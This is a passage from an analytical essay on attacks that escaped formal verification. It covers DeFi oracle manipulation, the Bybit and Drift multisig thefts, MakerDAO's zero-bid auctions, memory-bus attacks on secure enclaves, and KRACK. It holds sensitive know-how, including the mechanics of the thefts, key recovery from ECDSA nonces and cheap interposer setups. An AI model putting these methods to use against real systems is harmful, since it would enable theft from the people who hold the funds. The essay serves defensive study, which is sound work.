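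They hoped that designers would use such theorems to make manipulation cost more than any attacker could afford, but acknowledged that flash loans had made the result partly obsolete. The formula counts the attacker's overpayment as a loss, but an attacker who sells back to the pool in the same transaction recovers it before anyone else can trade. The theorem remains valid, but a lender that relied on it would be assuming that attackers can't reverse their trades so quickly. Designers again need payoff knowledge to foresee this failure, this time about what a flash loan costs and allows.

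### Finding safe limits when the price is wrong

A lender can also accept that its oracle will sometimes be wrong and work out how large an error it can survive. *Analysis of DeFi Oracles* (Deng, Beillahi and colleagues, 2024) presents OVer, a tool that automates this. OVer reads a contract's source code, extracts the checks that depend on a price, and turns them into formulas. Lending contracts usually add up a user's assets in a loop, which most analysis tools handle badly, so OVer replaces each loop with an equivalent sum. A solver then searches for settings that keep the contract safe for every price within a given error *δ*.

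For a loan, the requirement is that whenever the contract approves it at the reported prices, the loan is also within some limit *c*′ at the true prices. The worst case is that the oracle overstates the collateral by *δ* and understates the debt by *δ*, which gives

*c*′ = *c*(1 + *δ*)/(1 − *δ*).

With a limit of 70% and errors of up to 10%, the real limit is about 86%. The designers think they have a safety margin of 30%, but they have only about 14%. The margin disappears completely when *c*′ reaches 1, which happens at

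*δ* = (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

For a limit of 70%, that is an error of about 17%.

Deng and colleagues applied OVer to nine real protocols and an invented one, and it analysed each in less than ten seconds. They then compared the errors the protocols could survive with errors in the price of ether on its most volatile days between June 2020 and September 2022:

| Protocol | Error it can survive | Price source | Largest error found |
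|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 8% | Chainlink | 13.9% |
| dForce | 8% | Chainlink | 13.9% |
| Morpho | 9% | Chainlink | 13.9% |
| Euler | 9% | Uniswap | 42.5% |
| Warp | 20% | Uniswap | 42.5% |

All five could at times have approved loans worth more than their collateral. Compound, which could tolerate a 17% error, was at risk only in extreme cases. These comparisons are rough, because nobody knows the true price of ether at a given second. Deng and colleagues estimated the errors from the gaps between nearby price updates, and some of those gaps must have been real price changes.

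They also tested a common defence, using prices from an hour ago so that a brief manipulation has no immediate effect. In one case the delay reduced the error from 12.6% to 7.8%. In another period it raised the largest error from 3.3% to 15.3%, because the market had moved during that hour and the delayed prices, though not manipulated, were out of date.

A defender can combine OVer's method with the formula for the cost of manipulation. The lender in the worked example gives loans in dollars, so only the price of the collateral can be wrong, and the lender is safe until that price is a third too high. Raising the pool's price by a third costs

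*C*(1/3) ≈ $41,000,

if the attacker leaves the price there. That is alarmingly little for a lender with millions of dollars to lend.

The result still depends on which property the defender checks. OVer's main test for lenders is that no loan exceeds its collateral. An overpriced debt can't break that rule, because it makes the lender too cautious, so the Compound liquidations would have passed the test. Leshner described users who thought the protocol had "performed flawlessly" and others who thought it hostile to borrowers. A specification that protected borrowers would also have to forbid liquidating an account that is sound at the true price.

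### Where the calculation needs a forecast

When an oracle averages prices over time, the cost of an attack depends on how other traders react.

Suppose the lender in the example uses the average price over 30 minutes and the blockchain adds a block of transactions every 15 seconds, so that the average covers 120 blocks. Holding the price at $8,000 for one block raises the average only to

(119 × 2,000 + 8,000)/120 = $2,050.

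To raise the average to $8,000, the attacker has to hold the price there for the whole half hour. Meanwhile, anyone can make $1,000,000 by selling ether to the pool until the price is back at $2,000, and the attacker then has to overpay by another $1,000,000 to raise it again. The attack costs $1,000,000 if other traders never react and $120,000,000 if they restore the price after every block.

The payoffs support the higher figure, since a rational trader who notices a chance to make a million dollars at no cost will take it. But the Dai episode is a reason not to rely on this. Dai stayed far above a dollar on Coinbase for about 20 minutes while it traded near a dollar on other large exchanges. Anyone who moved Dai to Coinbase quickly enough could have made up to 30 cents per token. Either too few traders were watching, or they couldn't move their tokens in time.

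Lenders rely on quick reactions for liquidation too. OpenZeppelin showed in 2019 that Compound's liquidation bonus, then 5%, could push borrowers closer to insolvency if liquidators acted late. Suppose a borrower owes $96 against collateral worth $100. A liquidator repays $48 and takes $50.40, which leaves a debt of $48 against $49.60. The debt has risen from 96% of the collateral to almost 97%. This happens whenever the debt is more than 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the collateral. According to the auditors, whether liquidators act before then depends on how fast prices change, how congested Ethereum is, and how responsive the liquidators are and how much money they have.

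The 95% threshold is payoff knowledge, but whether liquidators respond is a question about human behavior. Liquidations can also change the prices that later decisions depend on. Lehar and Parlour found that selling liquidated collateral permanently lowers its price, which causes more liquidations. Compound treated these questions separately from the proof and hired another company, Gauntlet, to simulate how the protocol would fare under market stress.

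Forecasts of this kind require only a little knowledge of minds. A defender can use records of past trades to estimate how fast traders usually react, without modelling what any of them thinks. The estimate is least reliable in a panic, when trading least resembles the trades in those records.

A defender can also avoid the forecast by assuming that no other trader will ever help. In the example, that means planning for an attack that costs $1,000,000 rather than $120,000,000, and demanding much more collateral. A defender can use this worst-case assumption to check whether a lender is safe, but Deng and colleagues point out that limits that are too strict make a protocol unattractive to borrowers.

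## Social routes around verified multisig contracts

A multisig is a smart contract that acts only when a set number of its owners have signed. Exchanges keep customers' money in multisigs, and the teams behind trading and lending contracts use them to control their most powerful settings, so that stealing one owner's key is not enough to take the money or change the settings. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $285 million from the exchange Drift in April 2026. Both times the multisig received enough valid signatures, but the signers had not agreed to what the signatures were used to do.

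### What a multisig proof covers

Suppose a multisig has *n* owners and a threshold of *k* signatures. Let *x* be a transaction and *H*(*x*) its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of *x* changes. The main property to prove is:

if the contract executes *x*, then at least *k* different owners have signed *H*(*x*).

*Safe*, a widely used Ethereum multisig contract by George and Meissner, computes the hash that owners sign from ten details of the transaction, including its destination, its amount and a counter that prevents anyone from reusing signatures. The contract works out which owner made each signature and requires the owners' addresses to be in increasing order, so no owner counts twice. This protection doesn't extend to modules, which are add-on contracts that can act without fresh signatures once the owners have enabled them.

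A proof can also cover a multisig's settings. Green's *Solana formal verification* describes work on Squads, a multisig on the Solana blockchain. One property is that the threshold is always at least one and never more than the number of members. With a threshold of zero, anyone could act, and with a threshold above the number of members, nobody could. To test the verification tool, Green deleted the check that enforces these limits, and the tool produced a counterexample with 5,112 members and a threshold of 32,768.

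Owners want a stronger guarantee than either property provides. Let *Bᵢ* be the transaction owner *i* believes they are signing. The contract should execute *x* only if *Bᵢ* = *x* for at least *k* owners. But the contract receives only signatures, and nothing in its code or storage corresponds to *Bᵢ*. A lending contract has the same problem with prices, which it receives only as numbers.

### The Bybit theft

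Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, meaning one whose keys stay offline, and regularly moved some of it to a hot wallet for daily use. Each transfer needed three signatures. The signers prepared transfers on a web page run by Safe, the company behind the contract, and approved them on hardware devices. The theft went as follows:

1. The thieves took over the Mac of a developer at Safe. Elastic, a security company, thinks it likely from earlier campaigns that someone approached the developer on a service such as LinkedIn or Telegram and persuaded them to download a cryptocurrency-themed program.
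2. For two weeks the thieves imitated the developer's usual online activity while they probed Safe's cloud account, according to the security company Ackee. They then replaced part of the code behind the signing page.
3. The new code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code saved a copy of it, sent a different transaction to the signer's device, and afterwards put the original details back beside the new signature. The next signer therefore saw an ordinary transfer too.
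4. Three signers approved the hostile transaction.
5. The thieves sent it to Ethereum themselves, with the three signatures attached.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain what the transaction did. Bybit's wallet consisted of two contracts. A small one, the proxy, held the money, and its first storage slot held the address of a second contract that contained the rules, including the rule about signatures. The hostile transaction used an operation called delegatecall, which runs another contract's code and lets that code change the caller's own storage. The thieves had written a contract with a function named "transfer", which takes an address and an amount just as a token transfer does. It moved no tokens. It wrote the address into the first slot:

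slot 0 := address of the thieves' own rules.

Those rules required no signatures, and the thieves emptied the wallet in five more transactions.

The signers' devices could have revealed the switch, because they received the transaction the signers were really approving. But few people could read the important part, which was a long string of digits. The clearest sign was the operation type field, which held 1 (a delegatecall) instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer. Even that might not have looked odd, since Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to move some tokens.

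### Whether a proof covered Bybit's contract

Bybit used version 1.1.1 of Safe. The security company BlockSec gives the address of the rules contract that the wallet used before the theft, and Safe (2020) lists the same address as the master copy of version 1.1.1.

The Safe Foundation lists a formal verification of version 1.0.0 by Runtime Verification and an audit of version 1.1.1 by G0 Group. Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) covers a formal verification of a much later version, which finished five weeks before the theft. Bybit used version 1.1.1, which falls between the two formally verified versions, so the theft was not strictly an escape from a verified model. But the thieves didn't exploit any defect in the contract. It checked three valid signatures and did what they authorised, so a proof of the signature property for version 1.1.1 would have stayed true.

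People working on later proofs had already come across the weak point. A log of changes to Safe's code on the testing site Coveralls (2023) lists an "invariant for singleton address" (the address the thieves later overwrote) and an "optimistic assumption about DELEGATECALL". Nobody could prove that the address stays fixed if a delegatecall can run any code, so the assumption presumably excluded calls that tamper with the wallet's storage, such as the one three people signed at Bybit.

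### The Drift theft

Drift is an exchange that runs on Solana. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could use its administrative powers through a multisig, which QuillAudits identifies as version 4 of Squads. According to Squads, the security companies Certora and OtterSec had both formally verified that version. Certora finished its part in October 2023. If the program running on Solana matched the verified code, the Drift attack fully counts as an escape from a verified model.

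According to Drift's statement, as recounted in Devitt's *‘Six Months in the Making’* (2026), a group posing as a quantitative trading firm introduced itself to Drift contributors at a major conference in autumn 2025 and said it wanted to connect its business to the exchange. Its members kept meeting contributors in person over the next six months. They also deposited $1 million, according to SolanaFloor's *Six-Month DPRK Plot Behind Drift’s $285M Exploit Shocks Crypto Community*.

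On 23 March 2026 someone set up four durable nonce accounts, two of them linked to council members. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but one that uses a durable nonce stays valid until someone updates a number stored in the account, so someone else can use the signature days later. At least two council members signed such transactions, and the security company Range thinks someone had probably misrepresented what they were approving.

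A few days later Drift moved the council to a new multisig because one of its members was changing. According to Range, the old multisig had imposed a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, before an approved action took effect. The new one had no delay. The thieves obtained the two approvals they needed from the new council.

On 1 April, Drift made a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, the thieves sent their first transaction, which created a proposal to hand over the administrative powers and recorded one approval. Their next transaction, one second later, added the other approval and carried out the proposal. The thieves then removed the withdrawal limits and made Drift accept a token called CarbonVote as collateral. They had invented this token and given it a false price by trading it among themselves, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. The last of the main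 withdrawals came 61 seconds after the first approval.

It isn't settled how the thieves got the signatures. The Hacker News reports that Drift found no sign that anyone had stolen the owners' key-recovery phrases, and that it spoke of "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals". Council members may have approved something under a false description, or the thieves may have made the members' devices sign. Either way, the two signatures were valid even though neither member had decided to hand over control of Drift.

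### The audit that considered deception

Reith and Fritsch (2023), the auditors of Squads, had considered this danger in *Security Audit*. They were asked to examine resistance to social engineering as well as the code, which is unusual for a contract audit. They warned that nothing guarantees that a proposal matches its description. A member could describe a payment to one wallet but write instructions that pay another, and colleagues who didn't read the instructions carefully would approve the proposal. The auditors concluded that "such attacks can't really be addressed on-chain", and recommended educating users and giving them better tools.

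A harmful proposal to change a multisig's owners can look innocent. In one example, three people own a multisig that needs all three signatures. Two of them say that one has to replace a lost key, and propose removing the old key and then adding the new one. The third owner votes for the change. Removing the old key leaves two members and lowers the threshold to two. Adding the new key brings the membership back to three, but the threshold stays at two, so the two conspirators can now expel the third owner.

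Reith and Fritsch also found that an approved proposal never expired. Someone could set up a multisig alone, approve a large withdrawal, invite other members and use the approval months later. Squads responded by letting members cancel old approvals, although approved payments still go through if nobody cancels them. Cancellation couldn't have helped at Drift, where the first approval became public only one second before the second transferred the administrative powers.

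More than two years before the Drift theft, and so without the benefit of hindsight, this audit identified the assumption that members understand what they approve and gave a reason to doubt it.

### What the thieves knew about people

At Bybit, the thieves had to find a developer who would run a stranger's program and learn that developer's habits well enough to imitate them. They also had to predict that three signers would approve a routine transfer without studying their devices. Ackee thinks the thieves probably learned this in advance through social engineering.

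The Drift attackers had to know what a plausible trading firm looks and sounds like, which contributors were worth befriending, and what a council member would sign for an acquaintance. They also had to get two approvals again after the council changed.

How the thefts should be classified depends on what a defender needed to know. Reith and Fritsch knew nothing about Drift's council when they wrote their warning, and the council was not yet using the contract they were examining in the form the thieves later attacked. They only needed to consider that some members might not read carefully.

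### Letting every signer sign anything

A defender can go further and take the worst-case view of people, in which any signer may sign anything at any time.

Suppose the designers want a multisig to survive *f* deceived signers and to keep working when *u* signers are unavailable. The threshold then has to satisfy

*f* < *k* ≤ *n* − *u*.

Drift's council had *n* = 5 members and required *k* = 2 signatures, so it could withstand the deception of one member. A threshold of four would have withstood the deception of three, but the council could not have acted if two members were unavailable. To withstand the deception of all five, *k* would have to be at least six. The property that Green checked rules that out because five members could never provide six signatures.

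Protecting against that case requires a limit that the signers can't override. Safe lets owners install a guard, a contract that inspects each transaction and can block it. Ackee describes one that permits only listed destinations and blocks delegatecalls to any address that lacks special permission. This guard would have stopped the hostile upgrade at Bybit whatever the three signers believed. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, a purpose-built wallet that can send ether and tokens but has no delegatecall.

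So a defender who knew the contract and refused to rely on the signers, as the worst-case treatment requires, could have prevented the Bybit theft. Foreseeing the theft therefore required less knowledge of minds than the thieves' preparations suggest. However, a thief can still deceive the signers into changing the guard's list if they are able to change it, and if nobody can, the company can't pay anyone new.

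Drift's council is harder to replace with a fixed rule, because its job was to make decisions the designers couldn't make in advance, such as which new assets to accept. An unchangeable cap on withdrawals would have limited the loss, but it would also have trapped honest customers whenever many wanted to withdraw at once.

A delay is a compromise between a fixed rule and full discretion. Optimism's *Safer Safes*, a specification for a Safe extension, requires owners to schedule a transaction and wait before executing it. At first, any single owner can cancel it. Each cancellation raises the number of owners needed for the next one by one, up to the smaller of *k* and *n* − *k* + 1, so one hostile owner can't block every transaction forever. The number returns to one when a transaction goes ahead. The specification also requires a current owner to submit the transaction for execution, so thieves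 who had only signatures, as at Bybit, couldn't execute it themselves.

With five owners and a threshold of two, a thief would have to deceive two owners and avoid being stopped by the other three for the whole delay. The delay protects the owners only if one of them looks at the scheduled transaction and recognises it as hostile. Optimism doesn't list this among its five stated assumptions, which include that the Safe contracts are correct and that Ethereum processes transactions promptly. If Bybit's wallet had used a delay, owners who checked the schedule on the altered page could have seen an ordinary transfer there too.

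### Formal models of human error

In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (2016), David Basin, Saša Radomirović and Lara Schmid modelled people who make some mistakes and not others, a middle case between perfect signers and signers who might do anything. They treat a person as a party to the protocol, alongside the computers, and use the Tamarin prover to look for attacks or show that none exists.

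An analyst can model a fallible person in two ways. One starts with someone who knows the protocol and adds specific mistakes. The other starts with an untrained person who will send or accept whatever the attacker suggests, and adds rules that this person always follows, such as never telling anyone a password or always comparing a code with one they already have. The analyst can then find out which rules a protocol needs to be secure.

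Bybit's signing procedure can be examined in the same way:

| Rule that every signer follows | Result of the Bybit attack |
|---|---|
| None | Succeeds |
| Check that the web page shows the intended transfer | Succeeds, because the page shows it |
| Refuse if the device shows a delegatecall | Fails |
| Compare the hash on the device with one from a separate, clean computer | Fails |

Most signers would probably think of the second rule, but it gives no protection. We don't need psychology to see this. The third rule works, but it would also have blocked Bybit's legitimate transaction in January. The fourth gives stronger protection but is more tedious to follow.

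The model can't be used to fill in the left-hand column for a particular company. In the model, people always follow the rules, whereas a real signer may compare hashes carefully for a month and then stop. Rivas and colleagues consider it "highly likely" that people will sign without understanding what they see, and advise designers to plan for it. Someone who knows the signers could say more, for instance that one of them approves transfers from a phone during meetings.

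### How likely it is that all the signers are deceived

Companies keep using multisigs without fixed limits because they think it unlikely that enough signers will fail together. That depends on how closely the failures are connected. Suppose each of three signers would approve a disguised transaction one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

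If three signers each err with probability 0.1 and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three err at once is 0.001. If they always err on the same occasions, the chance is 0.1. A fourth signer with the same error rate would reduce the first figure to 0.0001 and leave the second unchanged. A defender can't tell from the individual error rates alone which figure is closer to the truth.

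An engineer can see some of the connections between signers. Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page, so one change to its code misled all of them. A company can reduce this risk by giving signers separate software. Other connections are purely social. A junior signer may copy a senior one, each signer may assume that somebody else has checked, or several may have befriended the same visitors at a conference.

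North Korean groups stole an estimated $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. About $1.46 billion of it, or 73%, came from the Bybit theft, which investigators blame on them. If they also carried out the Drift theft, they stole more than $300 million from January through the first days of April 2026, according to the analytics company Elliptic, and Drift's $285 million made up as much as 95% of that. The Hacker News, which reports these estimates, describes social engineering as these groups' main way of gaining access. Trail of Bits puts two earlier thefts in the same category, $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital.

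The percentages cover only one country's thefts, and a single event dominates each of them. They are also little help in estimating the risk to any particular multisig, because nobody has counted the failed attempts or the councils that no one tried to deceive.

A company could measure its risk by sending its signers a harmless disguised transaction and counting how many approve it. The test requires no theory of how signers think, and it would show whether they tend to be fooled together. But it measures only their vulnerability to the deception the company thought to try. Drift's council might well have rejected a strange request from an unknown sender, and the thieves spent six months and deposited $1 million to become known first.

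## Attacks that needed both kinds of knowledge, or neither

The Drift thieves deceived council members and gave a worthless token a false price, so their theft drew on knowledge of both psychology and payoffs. Other attacks draw on knowledge of both engineering and incentives, and some require neither, because a close reading of the design is enough to foresee them.

### MakerDAO's auctions without rival bidders

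MakerDAO is the organisation behind the stablecoin Dai. Borrowers create Dai by locking ether in a contract called a vault, and the ether must be worth at least 150% of the Dai. If its value falls below that, the protocol auctions it in lots of up to 50 ether to recover the debt and a 13% penalty. The bidders, called keepers, mostly use bots. Under the rules in March 2020, bids started low and rose, and a keeper won if nobody topped its bid within ten minutes. Once a bid covered the debt and the penalty, keepers competed by accepting less ether, and the vault's owner got the rest back.

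Suppose ether costs $114 and a vault holds 50 ether, worth $5,700, against a debt of 3,800 Dai. With the penalty, the auction has to raise 4,294 Dai. A keeper who pays the market price gets about 37.7 ether for that, and the owner gets back 12.3. But if no one else bids, a keeper can get all 50 for almost nothing. The protocol then has 3,800 unbacked Dai in circulation, and the owner loses the $1,900 that the ether was worth above the debt.

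This happened many times on 12 and 13 March 2020, after the price of ether collapsed. The research company Whiterabbit counted 1,462 auctions won by "zero bids", which cost $8.325 million, according to ForkLog's *MakerDAO’s Recent Trouble May Highlight Flaws In the Ecosystem*. That is about $5,700 per auction, which fits lots of 50 ether at $114. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports 4,447 auctions in total, so about a third went for almost nothing. It also reports a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai, close to the two-thirds of the loss expected from the example.

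### What MakerDAO had verified

In October 2019, a month before the system went live, MakerDAO announced in *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019) that its core contracts had been through formal verification. MakerDAO's *Formal Verification*, an undated page from before the launch, lists the auction contracts among those completed.

There is little evidence on whether those proofs matched the auction code that ran in March. The page doesn't identify a version. Trail of Bits' *MC Dai* (2019), a security review from two months before the announcement, found that the repository of proofs was out of sync with other parts of the project. MakerDAO said it would update past proofs, and it may well have done so before launch.

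The repository, dapphub's *k-dss*, specifies what each contract function does to storage. For example, a function that cancels debt has to change a Dai balance from *D* to *D* − *r*, provided that the caller has permission and no number goes out of range. Proving a similar specification for an auction could show that a higher bid replaces a lower one and that the last bidder can collect the ether, but not that a second bidder exists.

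MakerDAO knew about this limit. Its brief to auditors, *MCD Security Audit*, asked them to consider attacks that the verification didn't cover, including denial of service, front-running (getting ahead of someone else's transaction) and "incentive reasoning". If the deployed auction code matched the proofs, the zero bids escaped the verified model, because the contracts met their specification and still gave the collateral away.

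### Congestion, fees and four keepers

A block on Ethereum has room for a limited number of transactions, and in 2020 miners generally took those that offered the highest fees. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, the average fee rate on 12 March rose more than sixfold, and in some hours it rose far more. Price updates were also delayed. MakerDAO's feed showed $166 when ether was selling for about $130. When the feed updated, the reported price fell by more than 20% at once, and many vaults went into liquidation together.

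*Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) describes how this stopped the keepers' bots from placing bids. Many bots never checked whether a bid had gone through. Ethereum processes an account's transactions in numerical order, so if a bid dropped out of the queue because its fee was too low, miners might not accept the bot's later bids either, even with higher fees. With only ten minutes to respond, a bot could easily miss an auction.

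All of this is engineering except the prediction that thousands of people will trade at the same time, which is about human behaviour. That prediction takes very little insight, and a defender could make it from the records of earlier crashes. Knowledge of Ethereum is then enough to work out what happens when too many transactions arrive.

The incentive to bid nothing follows from the rules. Let *V* be the value of the lot, *b* the bid, *g* the transaction fee and *q* the chance that no higher bid arrives in time. A losing bidder gets the bid back, so the expected profit is

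*q*(*V* − *b*) − *g*.

If the lot is worth $5,700 and the fee is $10, a bid close to zero is worth making whenever *q* is more than 1 in 570, and a bidder doesn't have to be unusually greedy or clever to try it.

The number of rival bidders depended on particular people. MakerDAO counted only four active keepers. Its own foundation ran one, which had technical problems for several hours. Two others submitted the zero bids, and the fourth ran out of Dai during the rush to buy it. Someone who knew the four operators could have asked how much Dai each one held and how its bot set fees.

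A defender could have managed without that information by assuming that there might be only one bidder and working out what that bidder would pay. The defender therefore needed to know only the auction's payoffs and enough engineering to see that rival bids might not arrive. Trail of Bits had given some warning of the engineering problem in 2019. It reported that someone could reorder transactions to interfere with auctions, which it rated a low risk, and that a denial-of-service attack could obstruct the auctions in which MakerDAO sells new tokens to cover losses, which it rated a medium risk. Together these findings were probably enough to prompt a defender to ask what would happen if rival bids did not arrive, though neither predicted zero bids for collateral.

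It is still unclear whether someone made the congestion worse on purpose. Kjäer summarises an analysis that found accounts replacing useless transactions more than 20 times a minute, at fees slightly too low for miners to include them but too high for the network to discard them. This overloaded some of the network's computers and misled the programs that bots used to estimate fees. MakerDAO thought the evidence insufficient to decide. A deliberate flood would have taken more engineering skill than noticing that nobody else was bidding, but it would have exploited the same weakness in the auctions.

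MakerDAO first responded by lengthening the auctions and raising the maximum lot to 500 ether. It later replaced them with auctions in which the price starts high and falls, according to its *Liquidations 2.0*. A keeper who wants the ether for almost nothing now has to wait for the price to fall that far, and anyone else can buy first at a higher price that is still below market value. Keepers can also pay with a flash loan, so they no longer need a stock of Dai, according to ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit*.

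The new design still relies on somebody's transaction getting through before the price falls too far. That limit depends on the starting price and how fast the price falls. ChainSecurity's audit report, *Liquidations 2.0*, leaves the choice of parameters to a separate team running economic simulations.

### Enclaves on computers that somebody else owns

Intel's and AMD's server processors support enclaves, as Sancus does. These enclaves are meant to protect a customer from whoever runs the computer. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes them as separating who runs the chip from who secures it. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is running the code the customer asked for. A proof about a program inside an enclave would normally assume that outsiders can't read its memory or forge its attestations.

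In 2025 researchers published three attacks that broke these assumptions, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the result depends only on the data, the address and a key that stays the same. If *E* is the encryption, *K* the key, *a* the address and *d* the data, the memory always receives

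*E*(*K*, *a*, *d*).

Anyone watching can therefore tell when the same data returns to the same address, even without being able to decrypt it.

WireTap and TEE.fail use this to recover signing keys, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail*. To sign a message, the processor picks a fresh secret number *k* and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up a precomputed value in a table for each group of bits. If the table has 16 entries, each lookup depends on four bits of *k*. The attacker collects the encrypted form of every entry and matches each lookup to an entry, which reveals *k* piece by piece.

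One signature is enough. In the widely used scheme ECDSA, a signature contains two public numbers, *r* and *s*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *q*,

where *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *q* is a public constant and *d* is the private key. Once the attacker knows *k*, the only unknown left is

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *q*.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel's attestation system relies on, from a machine that the system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign attestations for programs running without protection. They also recovered keys from an AMD machine running signing code whose timing doesn't depend on the secret. The feature AMD had added to hide encrypted memory from the software managing the machine doesn't hide it from a device on the memory bus.

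Battering RAM interferes with memory instead of only reading it. Its interposer makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. KU Leuven, where the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros.

### Why the chip makers excluded physical attacks

Intel and AMD had both said that these enclaves don't fully protect against someone with physical access. Excluding physical attacks makes sense if nobody has both access to the machine and a reason to attack it. In a large data centre, outsiders who want the data can't get to the memory, and the company that can get to it would risk its business by attacking.

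Let *G* be what an operator gains by cheating, *C* the cost of the equipment, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* the loss if that happens. Cheating pays when

*G* > *C* + *pL*.

Suppose a cloud company could make $1 million from a customer's secrets but would lose $10 billion in business if anyone found out. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery would make cheating unprofitable. But the company's technicians have different payoffs, and one might accept a bribe that the company would refuse. A customer who relies on the exclusion also trusts the company to choose and supervise its staff, and judging whether it will do that well takes some knowledge of minds.

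Many blockchain projects use the same processors, but this reasoning fails for them because they let anyone join the network with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. The operator has unlimited access to the hardware, may be anonymous and often has something to gain. The operator also has little reputation to lose and is unlikely to be discovered, so *pL* is close to zero and the condition becomes *G* > *C*.

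Chuang and colleagues showed what an attacker could gain. BuilderNet, a system for assembling Ethereum blocks, handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month and uses enclaves to keep them confidential. A malicious operator could read the pending transactions and trade ahead of them without detection. Secret, a blockchain for private contracts with a market value of $57 million, gave every validator's enclave the same master key, so a single dishonest operator could expose the whole network by breaking into one machine.

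Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on a setup for watching the memory bus, which they built from second-hand equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, and some projects had dismissed physical attacks as laboratory exercises.

Intel and AMD still consider physical attacks of this type out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. A fix would also be difficult. Intel told the researchers that it couldn't change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers varied the encryption on every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to support a terabyte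 on servers.

### What a defender of an enclave had to know

The physical knowledge was available years earlier. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues spied on an enclave's memory traffic (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The 2021 CipherLeaks attack, listed in the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), used repeated ciphertexts to defeat carefully written cryptographic code on AMD processors. Anyone who combined the two results would have had good reason to doubt that encrypted memory was safe from someone with physical access to the machine.

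How much a defender needed to know beyond the physical facts depended on the defender's role. A chip maker deciding whether to exclude physical attacks had to consider who would own the machines and what they could gain. The designers of BuilderNet or Secret used enclaves because they had already decided that operators weren't trustworthy. They could have found the conflict by comparing their threat model with the chip maker's, before calculating any payoff or building any hardware. They then needed only physical knowledge to see that the conflict mattered, and they could judge its urgency from the price of the equipment.

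Chuang and colleagues report that several projects now check that a machine is in a recognised cloud data centre, or accept only processors known to be in safe places. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsements from organisations. These measures should stop physical attacks by anonymous operators. But the projects adopted enclaves to avoid having to trust whoever held the machine, and now they have to decide which organisations to trust.

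### KRACK and the key that a device installed twice

The 2017 attack KRACK (key reinstallation attack) required no such judgement. It affected WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages in a four-way handshake. The first two carry random numbers, from which both sides compute a session key. The router confirms the key in the third message, and the device acknowledges it in the fourth. The device installs the key after receiving the third message and numbers its encrypted packets from zero.

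Two sets of proofs covered this design. A 2005 analysis of the handshake had shown that the session key stays secret. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure "provided the nonces are never repeated", as Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) puts it. A nonce is a number for use only once, and here it is the packet number. In outline:

handshake: the key *K* is secret.

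encryption: if *K* is secret and no packet number repeats under *K*, the messages are confidential.

To combine them, someone also had to prove that no packet number repeats under *K*, and nobody had. Vanhoef, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, shows how to make one repeat:

1. The attacker gets between the device and the router and blocks the fourth message.
2. The router assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
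3. The device accepts it, installs the same key again and resets its packet number to zero.
4. The device encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the packet number. If the stream is 1011, the packet 0110 becomes 1101 and the packet 0011 becomes 1000, because a bit flips wherever the stream has a 1. Combining the two encrypted packets in the same way cancels the stream:

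1101 ⊕ 1000 = 0101 = 0110 ⊕ 0011.

If two packets are encrypted with the same key and number, an attacker who can guess one learns the other. Some WPA2 networks used a type of encryption that also lets the attacker forge packets when this number repeats.

The attack doesn't reveal the session key or let anyone impersonate the router in the handshake, so the 2005 theorem remains true. The theorem's model didn't include when a device installs the key. The result was worse on some versions of Linux and Android, which cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the standard suggested. When the third message came again, they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

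A defender didn't have to know anything about radio hardware or attackers' motives to foresee this. The usual threat model for such protocols already lets an attacker block and replay messages, the danger of repeated nonces was well known, and a later part of the standard included a diagram in which the device accepts the third message again after installing the key. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped this form of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, which violated the standard. (Both were still vulnerable to a similar attack on the messages that distribute a shared group key.)

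Vanhoef calls the idea "rather trivial in hindsight", but the attack came twelve years after the proof. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and mechanisms that seem unrelated to security can interact with the handshake. In 2018 Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, who also worked on the Sancus proof, bypassed the first countermeasures, partly by using a power-saving feature.

In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) built a model detailed enough to include the attack. It covers repeated messages, the sleep mode and the encryption itself, and lets an attacker exploit repeated nonces. The Tamarin prover finds key reinstallation attacks when the model leaves out countermeasures, and proves that the keys stay secret when suitable ones are included.

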